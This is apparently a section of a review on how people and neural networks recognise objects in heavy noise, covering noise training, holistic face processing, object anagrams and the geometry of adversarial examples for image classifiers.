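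To test their explanation, Yin and colleagues added waves of different frequencies, one at a time, to each picture. The standard network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Noise training made the network much more robust at high frequencies and slightly less robust at the lowest. When they restricted noise to a narrow band of low frequencies in another test, the standard network made less than half as many errors as the noise-trained one. Like noise training, filtering out fine detail before a network received the image improved results on noise and blur but worsened them on fog and contrast.

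The same paper reports an important exception to this explanation. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random "fog noise", which had the same average strength as fog at every frequency. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves but worse at recognising objects in fog. In the heaviest fog its accuracy was 46%, compared with 74% for a standard network. Fog noise matches the strength of fog's waves but not how they line up with one another or with the picture, so average frequency content alone can't predict whether training on one corruption will help with another.

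Jang and Tong report that, in their earlier work, training on a mixture of clear and blurred images made networks more robust to both blur and noise, with gains on 14 of 19 corruptions. Training on Gaussian noise gave only slight gains on blur. The account does not easily explain this result either, because if both methods worked simply by making a network rely less on fine detail, the transfer should have been more even.

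The loss of accuracy in fog is also avoidable. When Rusak and colleagues combined Gaussian noise with stylised images (photographs repainted in random artistic textures), accuracy in fog rose to 57%, above the standard network's 46%. Yin and colleagues found that AutoAugment, a varied set of changes to colour, contrast and geometry, improved results on nearly all the corruptions they tested.

### Training with most patches hidden

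Masked autoencoders, introduced in 2021, learn from images with missing regions instead of noise, and the first stage of training needs no labels. The training program cuts each image into patches, hides about 75% of them at random and has the network predict the missing pixels. Researchers then discard the part of the network that fills in the gaps and train the rest to name objects.

A picture of 224 by 224 pixels divides into 196 patches, each 16 pixels wide, and the network sees only 49 of them, a quarter. Averaging neighbouring pixels can't fill gaps that large, which pushes the network to learn how to predict one part of a picture from distant parts.

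Training a network to fill in hidden patches uses the same redundancy that helps a viewer recognise an image after pixel replacement. However, the network is given the locations of the gaps, so it gets no practice in working out which pixels are reliable. Success at this task is therefore not evidence that a network can tolerate pixel replacement.

### A noise-trained network as a model of human vision

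Jang and colleagues tested whether a network that outperforms people in noise also recognises objects the way people do. They trained a VGG-19 on a mix of clean images, images with pixel noise and images with phase-scrambled noise, using 20,800 photographs from the 16 test categories. It tolerated more of both types of noise than any of the 20 human observers or the eight standard networks. Like people, but unlike most of the standard networks, it also tolerated more pixel noise than phase-scrambled noise.

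When photographs emerged gradually from pixel noise, the noise-trained network's thresholds for individual images had a correlation of 0.53 with people's. The correlation was 0.24 for a standard VGG-19 that had received the same amount of extra training on clean photographs, so the improvement came from training on noise rather than from extra practice with the objects. Squaring these correlations shows that the noise-trained network predicted 28% of the variation in human thresholds and the standard network predicted 6%. Thresholds from two groups of people had a correlation of 0.94, which means one group's predicted 88% of the variation in the other's. The noise-trained network therefore still missed most of what makes one picture harder than another for people.

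The noise-trained network also matched human brain scans better. Eight people looked at 16 pictures, each shown clean, in pixel noise and in phase-scrambled noise. For every pair of the resulting 48 images, the researchers measured how similar the two patterns of brain activity were, and did the same for each layer of the networks. In layers 1 to 3, the networks matched the brain about equally well. From layer 4 onwards, the noise-trained network matched better, both in early visual areas and in areas that respond to whole objects.

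Training on noise left the first layer's filters almost the same, changed layers 2 to 17, and hardly changed the last two layers. In the standard network, noise disrupted activity more with each successive layer. In the noise-trained network, the disruption from pixel noise shrank from layer to layer, while the disruption from phase-scrambled noise stayed nearly constant. One would expect this if later layers combine evidence over larger areas.

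### Practice in people

Jang and Tong gave people similar training. In four sessions of about an hour each, twenty adults named 800 photographs as each emerged from pixel noise, with feedback and a bonus for early correct answers. Before and after the training, they took a test with new photographs shown for 200 milliseconds. They tolerated more noise after practice, so what they had learned applied to objects they hadn't seen before.

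Jang and Tong also trained six networks on the same 800 photographs. The networks started far behind people. After training, they scored higher than people had before practice, but not significantly differently from people after practice. Part of the advantage that noise-trained networks showed over people in 2021 may therefore have come from practice that the people had not been given.

The four-session experiment included all 16 categories, so it couldn't show whether people had learned about the noise or about how particular objects look in it. A second experiment could distinguish these because it trained another 32 people for three sessions, half of them on eight kinds of animal and half on eight kinds of inanimate object, and then tested everyone on both.

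The gains were specific to the type of category practised. All 16 people who had practised with animals improved on new animals, and 13 of the 16 who had practised with inanimate objects improved on those. Neither group improved significantly on the other's categories, even after 400 trials in the same type of noise. The evidence is weaker for the inanimate-object group, where the difference between practised and unpractised categories could have been due to chance (p = 0.099).

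This result counts against the idea that adults improve by becoming familiar with the noise itself, since such familiarity should have helped with every category. Standard networks did improve across categories, though more on the practised ones. But when Jang and Tong first trained the networks on mild noise until the networks performed about as well as people did before practice, further training helped only with the practised categories.

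General and category-specific gains arose in different parts of the network. Training only the first four layers of VGG-19 on either group of categories helped with both groups, while training only layers 13 to 19 helped almost exclusively with the practised group. Jang and Tong infer that people's early visual processing was already well adapted to noise before the experiment, and that practice refined later stages that represent objects.

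They think that people acquired this early robustness from everyday experience with rain, snow and fog. In the networks, experience with mild noise is enough to produce the human pattern of learning, but it may not be necessary. A visual system that had evolved to filter noise would also start out robust and gain little from practice. Experiments that train adults can't distinguish between these explanations, because every adult has had years of visual experience.

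## Whether recognition in noise depends on whole-object structure

In heavy noise, a viewer may recognise a dog without being able to make out its ear, eye or paw on its own. A natural explanation is that people recognise the dog as a whole, or "holistically", so damage to its parts matters little. But psychologists use "holistic" in many ways. Richler, Palmeri and Gauthier (2012), in *Meanings, Mechanisms, and Measures of Holistic Processing*, counted at least a dozen tasks that supposedly measure holistic processing of faces. They warn that researchers often test one meaning of the word and draw conclusions about all of them.

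For recognition in noise, "holistic" can stand for three different claims:

- Pooling: the recogniser combines evidence from all over the image instead of relying on one or two details.
- Coarse shape: the recogniser relies more on the object's overall form than on fine detail.
- Joint reading: the recogniser reads the arrangement of the parts together, and gains more from this than it would by adding up what each part shows on its own.

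### Why surviving noise does not prove joint reading

A template matcher can recognise an object in noise just by counting matching pixels. This is a counterexample to the argument for joint reading, which holds that recognition must depend on something beyond the parts because it still works when noise ruins them.

Suppose the same 128 by 128 black-and-white picture, with 98% of its pixels replaced, is cut into 16 square pieces. Each piece has 1,024 pixels, so the original leads by 0.02 × √1,024 = 0.64 standard deviations. From one piece, the matcher would pick the original over an unrelated picture about 67% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Over the whole picture, the lead is 0.02 × √16,384 = 2.56 standard deviations, and the matcher is right about 96% of the time. It reaches that accuracy just by adding up the weak evidence from the 16 pieces.

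The matcher also does not use the arrangement of parts. Rearranging the pieces of the noisy picture and of every stored picture in the same way would not change the number of matches. Recognising an image despite noise is therefore evidence of pooling. Evidence for joint reading has to come from experiments that rearrange the parts without altering them, or that compare performance on the whole with performance on the parts.

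### What faces show

Most of the evidence that people read the parts of an image jointly comes from faces. Young, Hellawell and Hay (1987), in *Configurational Information in Face Perception*, joined the top half of one familiar face to the bottom half of another. When the halves lined up, they seemed to fuse into a new, unfamiliar face, and people had trouble identifying the person in either half. Turning the pictures upside down removed this difficulty. A recogniser that handled each half separately would not have this difficulty, because the pixels in one half are the same whatever is next to it.

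Quinn et al. (2025), in *A composite face effect for vertically divided faces*, describe two explanations for this composite-face effect. Either the halves merge in perception, or people see them separately but fail to ignore the irrelevant one. Richler and colleagues favour the second explanation, and suggest that long experience with faces makes people attend to all the parts automatically. They also point out that models with separate representations of each part can reproduce the effect. Under either explanation, the effect impairs performance, so it does not show that processing the halves together would help anyone recognise a face in noise.

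In *Parts and Wholes in Face Recognition*, Tanaka and Farah (1993) tested whether people recognise a part better when they see it within the whole than when they see it alone. In each of three experiments, 20 students learned the names of six faces and six comparison pictures. They were then tested in two ways. For example, they had to choose Larry's nose from two noses shown alone, or choose Larry from two complete faces that differed only in the nose. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

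| What people had learned | Part shown alone | Part shown in the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Normal faces (first experiment) | 62% | 73% |
| Scrambled faces | 71% | 64% |
| Normal faces (second experiment) | 65% | 74% |
| Upside-down faces | 64% | 65% |
| Normal faces (third experiment) | 65% | 77% |
| Houses | 81% | 79% |

The rest of the face was the same in both options, so it gave no information about which to choose. Seeing it still raised accuracy by 9 to 12 percentage points, but only for normal upright faces. Students had also studied the houses and altered faces as wholes, so being tested in the format they had learned can't fully explain the gain.

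These pictures were clear, and Tanaka and Farah say that their task taxed memory rather than vision. They contrast it with earlier experiments near the limit of visibility, where conditions were closer to heavy noise. In those experiments, people saw a part better in a normal face than in a scrambled one, but no better than when the part was shown alone.

Holistic coding can't explain how people recognise a dog or a bottle in noise if it is special to faces. *Importance of the Inverted Control in Measuring Holistic Face Processing* defines holistic coding as a very strong perceptual integration across the face, and describes it as absent for other objects. The results with houses fit this view.

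Upside-down faces provide further evidence. Turning a face upside down preserves every pixel and every distance between features, yet makes the face much harder to recognise. The effect is smaller for most other objects. Many researchers conclude that people process the parts of an upright face together but those of an upside-down face one by one. However, *Facial inversion effects* reports that a forehead, eye, nose, mouth or chin shown alone is also harder to recognise upside down, so at least some of the difficulty must not depend on how the features are arranged.

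### Two-tone faces

Two-tone pictures of faces, known as Mooney faces, provide another kind of evidence that viewers interpret the parts of an image together. A black patch in such a picture could be an eye socket, a shadow or hair, and viewers can't tell which from the patch alone. *A psychophysical evaluation of techniques for Mooney image generation* explains that viewers have to resolve these ambiguities to understand the picture. Since knowing the content beforehand helps, viewers may need some idea of the whole face before they can identify its parts.

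It doesn't follow that they read the arrangement jointly. Turning greys into black and white is not random and leaves large areas of light and dark in the right places. A coarse face template could respond to two dark patches above a third without identifying any of them as an eye or a mouth.

In *Convolutional neural networks lack human-level robustness*, Zhao, Parde and Tong (2025) compared people with two convolutional networks, AlexNet and VGG-19, on pictures of ten celebrities. Some pictures were blurred, some were two-tone, and some of each had light and dark reversed, as in a photographic negative.

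| Picture | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 97.1% | 96.7% |
| Blurred, light and dark reversed | 69.8% | 24.2% |
| Two-tone | 76.2% | 37.5% |
| Two-tone, light and dark reversed | 53.1% | 18.0% |

The networks matched people on blurred faces, so the loss of fine detail can't explain why they failed on two-tone faces. One possibility is that people, unlike the networks, work out which patches are shadows. That would also explain why people find the faces harder to recognise when light and dark are reversed. Another is that the networks failed because they had trained on ordinary photographs and two-tone pictures were unfamiliar. Tests by Geirhos and colleagues show how badly networks can do on unfamiliar noise. Both network designs are more than ten years old, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

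### Comparing the whole with the sum of its parts

In *The Perception of a Face Is No More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, Gold, Mundy and Tjan (2012) derived a testable prediction from joint reading. On each trial, one of six faces appeared at low contrast for half a second, and the observer chose which of the six it was. Small windows revealed either a single feature (the left eye, right eye, nose or mouth) or all four together. For each condition, the researchers found the contrast at which the observer was right half the time, compared with 17% for guessing.

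Sensitivity, S, is 1 divided by that contrast. For an observer who combines separate pieces of evidence perfectly, the squared sensitivities add up, which gives an integration index:

Φ = S²(all four) / [S²(left eye) + S²(right eye) + S²(nose) + S²(mouth)]

If Φ is 1, observers recognise the whole exactly as well as their sensitivity to the separate parts predicts. Processing the parts together should raise Φ above 1, and losing evidence while combining them lowers it below 1. Suppose an object has four features, and an observer needs a contrast of 10% to recognise each one alone. With all four shown together, the observer needs 5% if Φ is 1 and 3.5% if Φ is 2. An observer who used only one feature would still need 10%, which gives a Φ of 0.25.

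| Features shown | Average Φ | Contrast needed in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Upright, on plain grey | 0.82 | 5.5% |
| Upright, within an average face | 0.84 | 5.5% |
| Upside down, on plain grey | 0.51 | 7.0% |
| Upside down, within an average face | 0.61 | 6.4% |

People combined upright features almost perfectly, with no sign of a further gain. Placing the features in an average face, which made them look much more like a real face, did not change this. Turning the features upside down made people worse at combining them, although on average it did not affect sensitivity to single features. Arrangement therefore affected how completely people pooled the evidence. Each upright condition had only five observers, and their scores varied considerably.

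A template matcher would have a Φ of 1, since its evidence adds up pixel by pixel. But a template is also holistic by Tanaka and Farah's definition, because it has no internal part structure. Someone could therefore store faces as undivided wholes and still show none of the joint reading that Φ measures.

The test also differs from recognising heavily corrupted images. The faces were hard to recognise because they were faint. Gold and colleagues added some noise for technical reasons, but it was too weak to affect what people perceived. People may combine features differently when strong noise covers a picture of normal contrast.

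Shen and Palmeri (2014), in *The perception of a face can be greater than the sum of its parts*, raised a more serious objection. The six faces had essentially the same layout, so the spacing of the features did not help to tell them apart. When Shen and Palmeri used faces with similar layouts, they found an index close to that of Gold and colleagues. When the layouts varied as much as those of real faces, the index was significantly above 1.

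This is the most direct evidence that joint reading can help people recognise something. The gain makes sense because someone who sees only an eye can't judge how far it is from the mouth. Everyday objects differ in layout even more than faces do, so they might show a larger gain, but neither group tested them. Gold, Barker and colleagues (2014) extended the original result to familiar faces in *The perception of a familiar face is no more than the sum*, so familiarity alone did not produce the gain that varied layouts did.

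Word recognition is a clear case of people failing to benefit from whole-object structure. Pelli, Farell and Moore found that efficiency was inversely proportional to the number of letters, even for the five most common three-letter words. Readers could not identify a word unless its letters were separately identifiable. If they recognised familiar words by overall shape, they should have been able to identify words whose letters were too faint to identify individually.

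Dubois, Poeppel and Pelli (2013), in *Seeing and Hearing a Word*, use a summation index, k, to describe how well people combine n parts. Efficiency for the whole is n^(k − 1) times the efficiency for one part, so k = 1 means perfect combination. For the letters of a word, k is about 0.1. A reader therefore needs about 3.5 times (4^0.9) as much signal energy to identify a four-letter word as to identify one letter, while an ideal observer would need the same energy for both.

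After surveying 23 papers, Dubois and colleagues concluded that people combine cues efficiently only when they perceive them as aspects of the same object. That would explain the difference between faces and words if an eye and a mouth count as aspects of one face but the letters of a word count as separate objects. However, for most of the papers Dubois and colleagues had to guess what observers perceived as one object, which makes the rule flexible and hard to refute.

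### Which pixels people use in a noisy face

Sekuler, Gaspar and colleagues (2004), in *Inversion Leads to Quantitative, Not Qualitative, Changes in Face Processing*, used random noise to find out which parts of a face influence recognition. On each trial, one of two faces appeared in fresh white noise for half a second, and the observer chose between them. By chance, the noise sometimes made one face look more like the other. For each observer, the researchers averaged the noise from the trials answered "A" and, separately, from those answered "B", then subtracted the second average from the first. Where the two averages clearly differed, the noise had swayed the observer's choice. Each map of these differences took 10,000 trials.

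People needed 53% more contrast to recognise the upside-down faces than the upright ones, but they used the same part of the picture for both. The area around the eyes and eyebrows made up only 12.6% of the image but contained 75% of the influential pixels for upright faces and 77% for upside-down ones. The correlation between people's maps and the ideal observer's map was 1.72 times as high for upright faces as for upside-down ones, so people made better use of the same region when the face was upright.

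The eyes and eyebrows were also where the two faces differed most, so concentrating on them made sense. A task with more varied faces might have spread people's attention more widely. The averaging method can detect only influences that add up pixel by pixel. People did slightly better than these influences predicted, so something else, possibly joint reading, must have contributed a little, but it contributed about as much for upside-down faces as for upright ones.

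### Why a visible obstacle helps

People can also benefit from a part of the picture that shows nothing of the object. Johnson and Olshausen (2005), in *The recognition of partially visible natural objects*, hid parts of photographed objects behind solid-coloured ovals. A second version showed exactly the same fragments of each object, but the ovals lay behind the object and the parts they had covered were missing.

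Twelve people viewed such pictures with 60% of the object missing and no hint of what it was. They said they could name the object in 92% of the pictures with ovals in front and 80% of those with deletions. Overconfidence about the pictures with ovals is unlikely to explain this difference, because people also answered a follow-up question less accurately after seeing the pictures with deletions.

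In another experiment, 40 people read an object's name before each picture and decided whether it matched. When it did match, they were right 78.2% of the time if ovals covered parts of the object and 74.5% if parts were deleted. The difference was negligible with 15% of the object missing and largest with 75% missing. It appeared even when a mask followed the picture after only 40 milliseconds.

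Johnson and Olshausen suggest that the visual system works out which surface is in front. If an oval hides part of a violin, the violin's outline can continue behind it, which is called amodal completion. If that part is deleted instead, nothing explains the gap, so the edge of the gap looks like an edge of the violin. The visible fragments were identical in both versions, so people don't simply add them up.

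An obstacle also shows which pixels to ignore, which can help even without any joint reading. In the black-and-white example with 90% of pixels replaced, the image can carry at most 118 bits to a recogniser that doesn't know which pixels are false. A recogniser that does know can use only the intact pixels, about 1,638 of them, each worth one bit. Pixel replacement usually hides which pixels are false. The experiment did not include noise, so it can't show whether people ever see speckle as a layer in front of the object.

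### Arrangement and shape bias in networks

Researchers have often used shape bias to judge whether a network recognises whole objects. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, object that this measure only compares a network's use of shape with its use of texture, so it can rise because the network has become better at using shape or worse at using texture. Removing the misleading texture from the background of the test pictures also raised scores across a wide range of networks, although the networks themselves had not changed.

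Experiments that alter shape directly avoid this problem. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018) found that networks could make some use of silhouettes, which have no internal lines to interfere, but did far worse than people. In 2022 James Elder of York University and Nicholas Baker of Loyola College cut silhouettes across the middle, flipped the lower half and rejoined the pieces. The resulting "Frankensteins" confused people but not convolutional networks, according to EEDesignIt's *Brightest AI Models Don't Match Human Visual Processing*. The networks seem to have relied on local pieces of outline, which the flip left intact.

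Doshi and colleagues see two weaknesses in this method. Flipping half of a symmetrical shape changes nothing, and a plain silhouette can hide subtle differences in arrangement. Their own test uses object anagrams, which are pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square patches. For example, the patches form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another.

They made the pairs with a diffusion model. At each step, the model estimated the noise in the picture twice, once with the patches in the wolf's order and once with them in the elephant's. The program rearranged the second estimate into the wolf's order, combined it with the first and used the result to remove some of the noise. The finished picture fitted both descriptions, one in each order.

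The test has 72 pairs of pictures, covering nine kinds of animal. A network scores a point only if it classifies both pictures in a pair correctly, so random guessing would score 1 in 81, or about 1.2%. A network that ignored the order of the patches would classify both pictures as the same animal and score zero.

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet | Anagram pairs named |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP transformer, trained on pictures with text | 74.96% | 77.78% |
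| DINOv2 transformer, trained without labels | 84.1% | 61.11% |
| Transformer trained on labelled pictures | 76.35% | 23.61% |
| BagNet with 33-pixel windows | 61.28% | 5.5% |
| BagNet with 17-pixel windows | 55.08% | 1.38% |
| BagNet with 9-pixel windows | 41.38% | 2.78% |

The SigLIP network and the transformer trained on labels have similar designs and almost the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, but SigLIP named both pictures in 56 pairs and the other transformer in only 17. Training must account for much of this difference, though the comparison can't separate the effect of the training method from that of the training pictures. The best of the 86 networks came close to the human score, so a general claim that networks can't use arrangement is out of date.

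Shape bias correlated only moderately with the anagram scores (r = 0.64). Training on stylised pictures and training against adversarial examples both raised shape bias but did little to improve the anagram score.

Three BagNets, which process an image through small windows and cannot relate distant parts, served as a control. If the joins between patches had created revealing local features, such as a complete ear, a BagNet might have used them to pass the test. All three scored close to chance, which rules out very small clues but not clues larger than 33 pixels that are still much smaller than the animal.

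In a further experiment, Doshi and colleagues blocked some of the attention links inside DINOv2, one layer at a time. The network divides an image into patches 14 pixels wide, much smaller than the pieces of the anagram. The anagram score fell sharply when each patch could use information only from patches up to two steps away, most of all in the middle layers, but hardly changed when each patch could use only more distant ones. The transformer trained on labels depended less on distant links. Because the researchers intervened directly in the network, the results are good evidence that DINOv2 needs long-range links to solve anagrams.

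However, solving anagrams does not strictly require joint reading. A template matcher with stored copies of both pictures would solve them by checking which pixels are where, and a network would solve them if it recorded each part's position separately and added up the evidence. The test excludes recognisers that ignore position, but showing that a network gains more from the whole than from the sum of its parts would require a comparison like that of Gold and colleagues.

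### Anagram scores and robustness to noise

Networks that did better on anagrams also tended to be better at recognising pictures in noise. Across the 86 networks, robustness to noise had a correlation of 0.81 with anagram score and 0.62 with shape bias. Squaring these correlations, anagram score accounts for about 66% of the variance in robustness, and shape bias for about 38%.

Using the arrangement of an object's parts well may help a network recognise it in noise, but the correlation can't establish this. Some of the networks with the highest anagram scores were trained on huge collections of web pictures, which could improve both abilities separately. The 86 networks also include several versions of the same designs, so they amount to fewer than 86 independent cases.

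Reliance on coarse detail is another possible common cause. The anagram score correlated even more strongly (0.83) with a test of which spatial frequencies a network needs to recognise objects. A network that depends less on fine detail should tolerate pixel noise better, and it might also be better at recognising the overall form of a wolf made from patches.

Training that isn't designed to teach arrangement can also make a network tolerate noise. Jang and colleagues trained a VGG-19 on ordinary labelled photographs, changed only by adding noise, and it tolerated more noise than any of their human observers. Its anagram score is unknown, so it might still have learned to use arrangement as a side effect.

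The attention-blocking method could provide a better test. If blocking long-range links made DINOv2 much worse at recognising noisy pictures but barely worse at recognising clean ones, those links would be a cause of its robustness to noise. Even then, the links might only pool weak evidence. Doshi and colleagues measured the effect of blocking on anagrams, but not on noisy photographs.

### Verdict on the three claims

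The strongest support is for pooling, which means combining evidence from many parts of an image. When noise is heavy enough, no small part holds enough evidence on its own, so any successful recogniser has to pool. How well people do this depends on what they are looking at. They pool the features of an upright face almost perfectly but the letters of a word poorly.

Coarse shape explains part of the robustness to independent pixel noise, because averaging nearby pixels removes the noise but keeps the coarse shape. Blurring the input also made networks' mistakes more like people's. But coarse shape does not have this advantage when the noise is correlated across pixels, and it did not enable networks to recognise two-tone faces as well as people do.

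People read the parts of a face jointly, at least when they remember faces or when the layouts of the faces vary. Whether joint reading helps them recognise everyday objects in heavy noise remains unproven, and the template matcher shows that recognition in such noise is possible without it. A direct test would measure the integration index for objects such as dogs and chairs, with varied layouts and most of their pixels replaced.

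## Why networks that tolerate random noise fail under small chosen changes

A recogniser that combines weak evidence from thousands of pixels can withstand heavy random noise because errors in different pixels mostly cancel. The same design helps an adversary, who can change each pixel slightly in the direction that favours a wrong answer so that the small effects add up.

### Random and chosen directions

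The difference is easiest to calculate for a linear classifier. It multiplies each of an image's d values by a fixed weight, adds up the products and picks one of two categories, depending on whether the total exceeds a threshold. We can treat the image as a point in a space with d dimensions, one for each value. The images whose totals equal the threshold form a flat boundary in this space, and only movement at right angles to the boundary changes the total. An adversary who knows the weights can move the image straight towards the boundary. If the boundary is a distance r away, a change of length r reaches it, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the values.

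Random noise rarely points that way. The squared components of a random change of length 1, measured along d perpendicular directions, add up to 1. Chance favours no direction, so the squared component towards the boundary averages 1/d, and its typical size is 1/√d. To reach the boundary, a random change therefore needs a length of about

r√d

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, and √d is about 388. Random noise must be roughly 388 times as long as the best chosen change to have the same effect.

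Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended this result to partly random noise. Chance picks m directions, and the adversary can combine them freely. Each one captures on average 1/d of the squared length of the direction that matters, so together they capture m/d, and the required length falls to

r√(d/m)

For the same picture, letting an adversary combine ten random directions reduces the factor from 388 to 123. If m is 1% of d, the factor is only 10. An adversary with little freedom can therefore do much better than random noise. In one demonstration, the researchers used only combinations of faintly written words, such as "SPAIN" and "2016", and still made a network label a picture "pineapple" without visibly changing it.

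The boundaries of neural networks curve, so the formula applies only if the boundaries are nearly flat around the image. Fawzi and colleagues tested the formula on four convolutional networks, including VGG-19, by searching for the shortest damaging change within random sets of directions. Even when m was 1% of d, the average lengths were within 10% of the predicted ones.

The factor of 388 for purely random noise has weaker support, because it applies to the case m = 1, far below the smallest m tested. The proof requires a flatter boundary as m gets smaller. The researchers could estimate the boundary's curvature only from two-dimensional slices, and they report that it was low enough for m = d/1,000.

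### How close the boundary is

The square-root rule gives the ratio between random and chosen changes. Their actual sizes depend on r, the classifier's margin for a particular image.

A template matcher can have a very wide margin. In the 128-by-128 black-and-white example, suppose two stored pictures differ in 8,192 of the 16,384 pixels. If an adversary flips 4,096 of the pixels where they differ, the altered image matches both pictures equally well, and one more such flip produces the wrong answer. Random replacement at p = 0.9 flips far more pixels, about 7,373, but half of these flips fall where the two pictures agree and have no effect on the comparison. That leaves about 3,686 harmful flips, which is 9 standard deviations below the 4,096 needed for a tie.

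The 4,096 chosen flips affect a quarter of the picture, so anyone would notice them. They also put the image exactly halfway between the two stored pictures, where no recogniser could tell which was the original. With pixel values running from 0 (black) to 1 (white), this change has a length of 64.

Networks fail at much smaller changes because their margins are much narrower. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) searched for errors near a photograph of a panda. A change of length 0.189 made an ImageNet network label it a miniature poodle. Changing about 2,300 colour values by one grey level out of 255 gives the same length. When they accepted any wrong answer, they found one with a change of length 0.024, equivalent to changing 37 values by one level.

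A classifier can have perfect accuracy and still have a tiny margin. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the example of square images that each contain one line, vertical in one category and horizontal in the other. Every pixel is also brighter by a tiny amount *a* in the first category and darker by *a* in the second. A linear classifier can sort these images perfectly by total brightness, ignoring the line, but shifting every pixel by *a* fools it. No linear classifier that sorts them perfectly has a wider margin. A more flexible classifier can detect the line's direction by multiplying pairs of pixels together. In tests on images of two by two pixels, fooling this classifier required a visible change to the line.

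### From errors in noise to nearby errors

A network's mistakes in random noise can indicate how close its nearest error is. Suppose that researchers make many copies of one image, add fresh Gaussian noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.1 to each, and find that a network misreads 1% of the copies. Suppose also that the network's errors fill a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. Only the noise's component towards that boundary matters, and its standard deviation is 0.1 however many dimensions there are. A normal distribution exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time, so the boundary must be 2.33 × 0.1 = 0.23 away. In general,

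distance = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

where μ is the error rate and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

The noise is much longer, with a typical length of σ√d. That is 5.5 for the 32-by-32 colour pictures of CIFAR-10, a standard test set with ten categories, and 39 for a picture with 150,528 values. A network could therefore withstand 99% of random changes of length 39 and still misclassify the picture after a chosen change about 1/170 as long.

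Ford and colleagues checked this prediction on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misread 1% of the noisy copies, then searched for the nearest error. Most of the distances were close to the prediction. For the panda image, the network answered "miniature poodle" on 0.1% of copies with noise of σ = 0.08. That rate predicts an error at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. They conclude that adversarial examples need no special explanation, because they are about as close as you would expect from a network's ordinary mistakes in noise.

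The half-space assumption does not always hold. For a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks, errors were further away than predicted. A network trained to resist attacks on handwritten digits departed from the assumption even more. It appears to turn each pixel black or white first, which removes small changes but does not help with large ones. When pepper noise affected 20% of the pixels, its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4% for an ordinary network. A network that resists small chosen changes can therefore tolerate heavily corrupted pixels less well than an ordinary one.

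For images that already contain noise, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality makes the assumption unnecessary. Whatever the shape of the error region, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. Errors are farthest from the typical noisy copy when the region is a half-space. The inequality does not limit how far the clean image can be from an error.

If the half-space model is roughly right, a network needs an extremely low error rate in noise to have a wide margin. To keep the nearest error at a distance of 5, it would have to misread fewer than one in 10¹⁵ noisy copies at σ = 0.6. Training on noise falls far short. When Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise with σ = 0.15, it correctly named 99.9% of the training pictures in that noise but only 77.5% of new ones.

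### Attacks on a few pixels

An adversary can also make large changes to a few pixels and leave the rest untouched. If all of a linear classifier's weights have the same size, changing 1.6% of the pixel values by the full brightness range shifts the total as much as changing every value by 4 levels out of 255. A mid-grey value can move only half the range, so the adversary would need to change twice as many of those. If the weights differ, the adversary can change fewer values by picking those with the largest weights.

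*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2018) describes one such attack, LaVAN, which can succeed by altering only 2% of the pixels, near the border and away from the main object. It made a network label a daisy a jaguar and a subway train a milk can. Randomly replacing 2% of the pixels would reduce a template matcher's lead by only 2%. The altered pixels sometimes look like a miniature object from the wrong category, so the attack may work by adding evidence for a second object instead of hiding the first.

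Robust accuracy is the share of images that a network still names correctly under attack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports robust accuracies from 42.2% to 62.3% for four of the strongest ImageNet networks. The networks were tested with AutoAttack, a standard set of automated attacks, which could change every pixel value by up to 4 levels out of 255. These figures do not measure robustness to attacks that change only a few pixels but change them by far more than 4 levels.

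### A limit on every classifier, including people

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, proved a limit on robustness that also applies to few-pixel changes. Their theorem covers all possible images of n by n pixels with h colour channels, and any category that contains no more than half of these images. For more than a share 1 − q of the images in the category, it is possible to move the image out of the category by changing at most

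2 + n√((h/2) ln(2/q))

of its values. With n = 224, h = 3 and q = 0.01, this comes to 633 of the 150,528 values, or 0.4%. The theorem shows that such changes exist, but not how to find them.

To see why the limit grows with n rather than with the number of pixels, n², suppose a classifier only checks whether an image's total brightness is above or below the midpoint. In a random image with hn² values, the total typically differs from the midpoint by an amount proportional to √(hn²) = n√h, because most of the random variation cancels. Changing about that many values is therefore enough to change the classifier's answer. Dai and Gifford proved that, for a given number of channels and brightness levels, no classifier can beat this crude one by more than a constant factor.

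The theorem also applies to people. Dai and Gifford imagine someone who labels images or leaves them unlabelled, while a computer repeats the earlier answer whenever an image comes up again. Almost all possible images look like random static, so the person would leave more than half of them unlabelled. The labelled images then form a category small enough for the theorem to apply, so changing a few hundred values could turn almost any of them into an image the person would not label.

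The theorem doesn't show that a clear photograph can fool people in this way, because it gives every possible image equal weight and photographs are a tiny minority. Noisy images vastly outnumber clean ones, so most of the images that a person would label are probably so noisy that the person can only just make them out. Every ordinary photograph could be far from the boundary without contradicting the theorem.

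The change can also be easy to see. Dai and Gifford give the example of line drawings. A few strokes on a blank page affect a small share of the pixels but can turn the page into a picture of something.

### Whether adversarial images affect people

Zhou and Firestone tested whether people could work out how networks had classified adversarial images. They told participants that a machine had labelled each image and, in seven of the eight experiments, asked them to guess its answer. Many of the images were "fooling images", patterns that depict no obvious object but that a network labels with confidence. When participants chose between the network's label and a random alternative, they picked the network's label 74% of the time. When all 48 labels were available, 88% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance.

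The 88% figure makes the agreement look stronger than it was. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers point out in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) that participants counted as above chance if they matched the network on just two of 48 images. The average participant matched the network on about 10% of the images, compared with 2% for guessing, and none of the 335 people who chose among 48 labels matched it on half the images.

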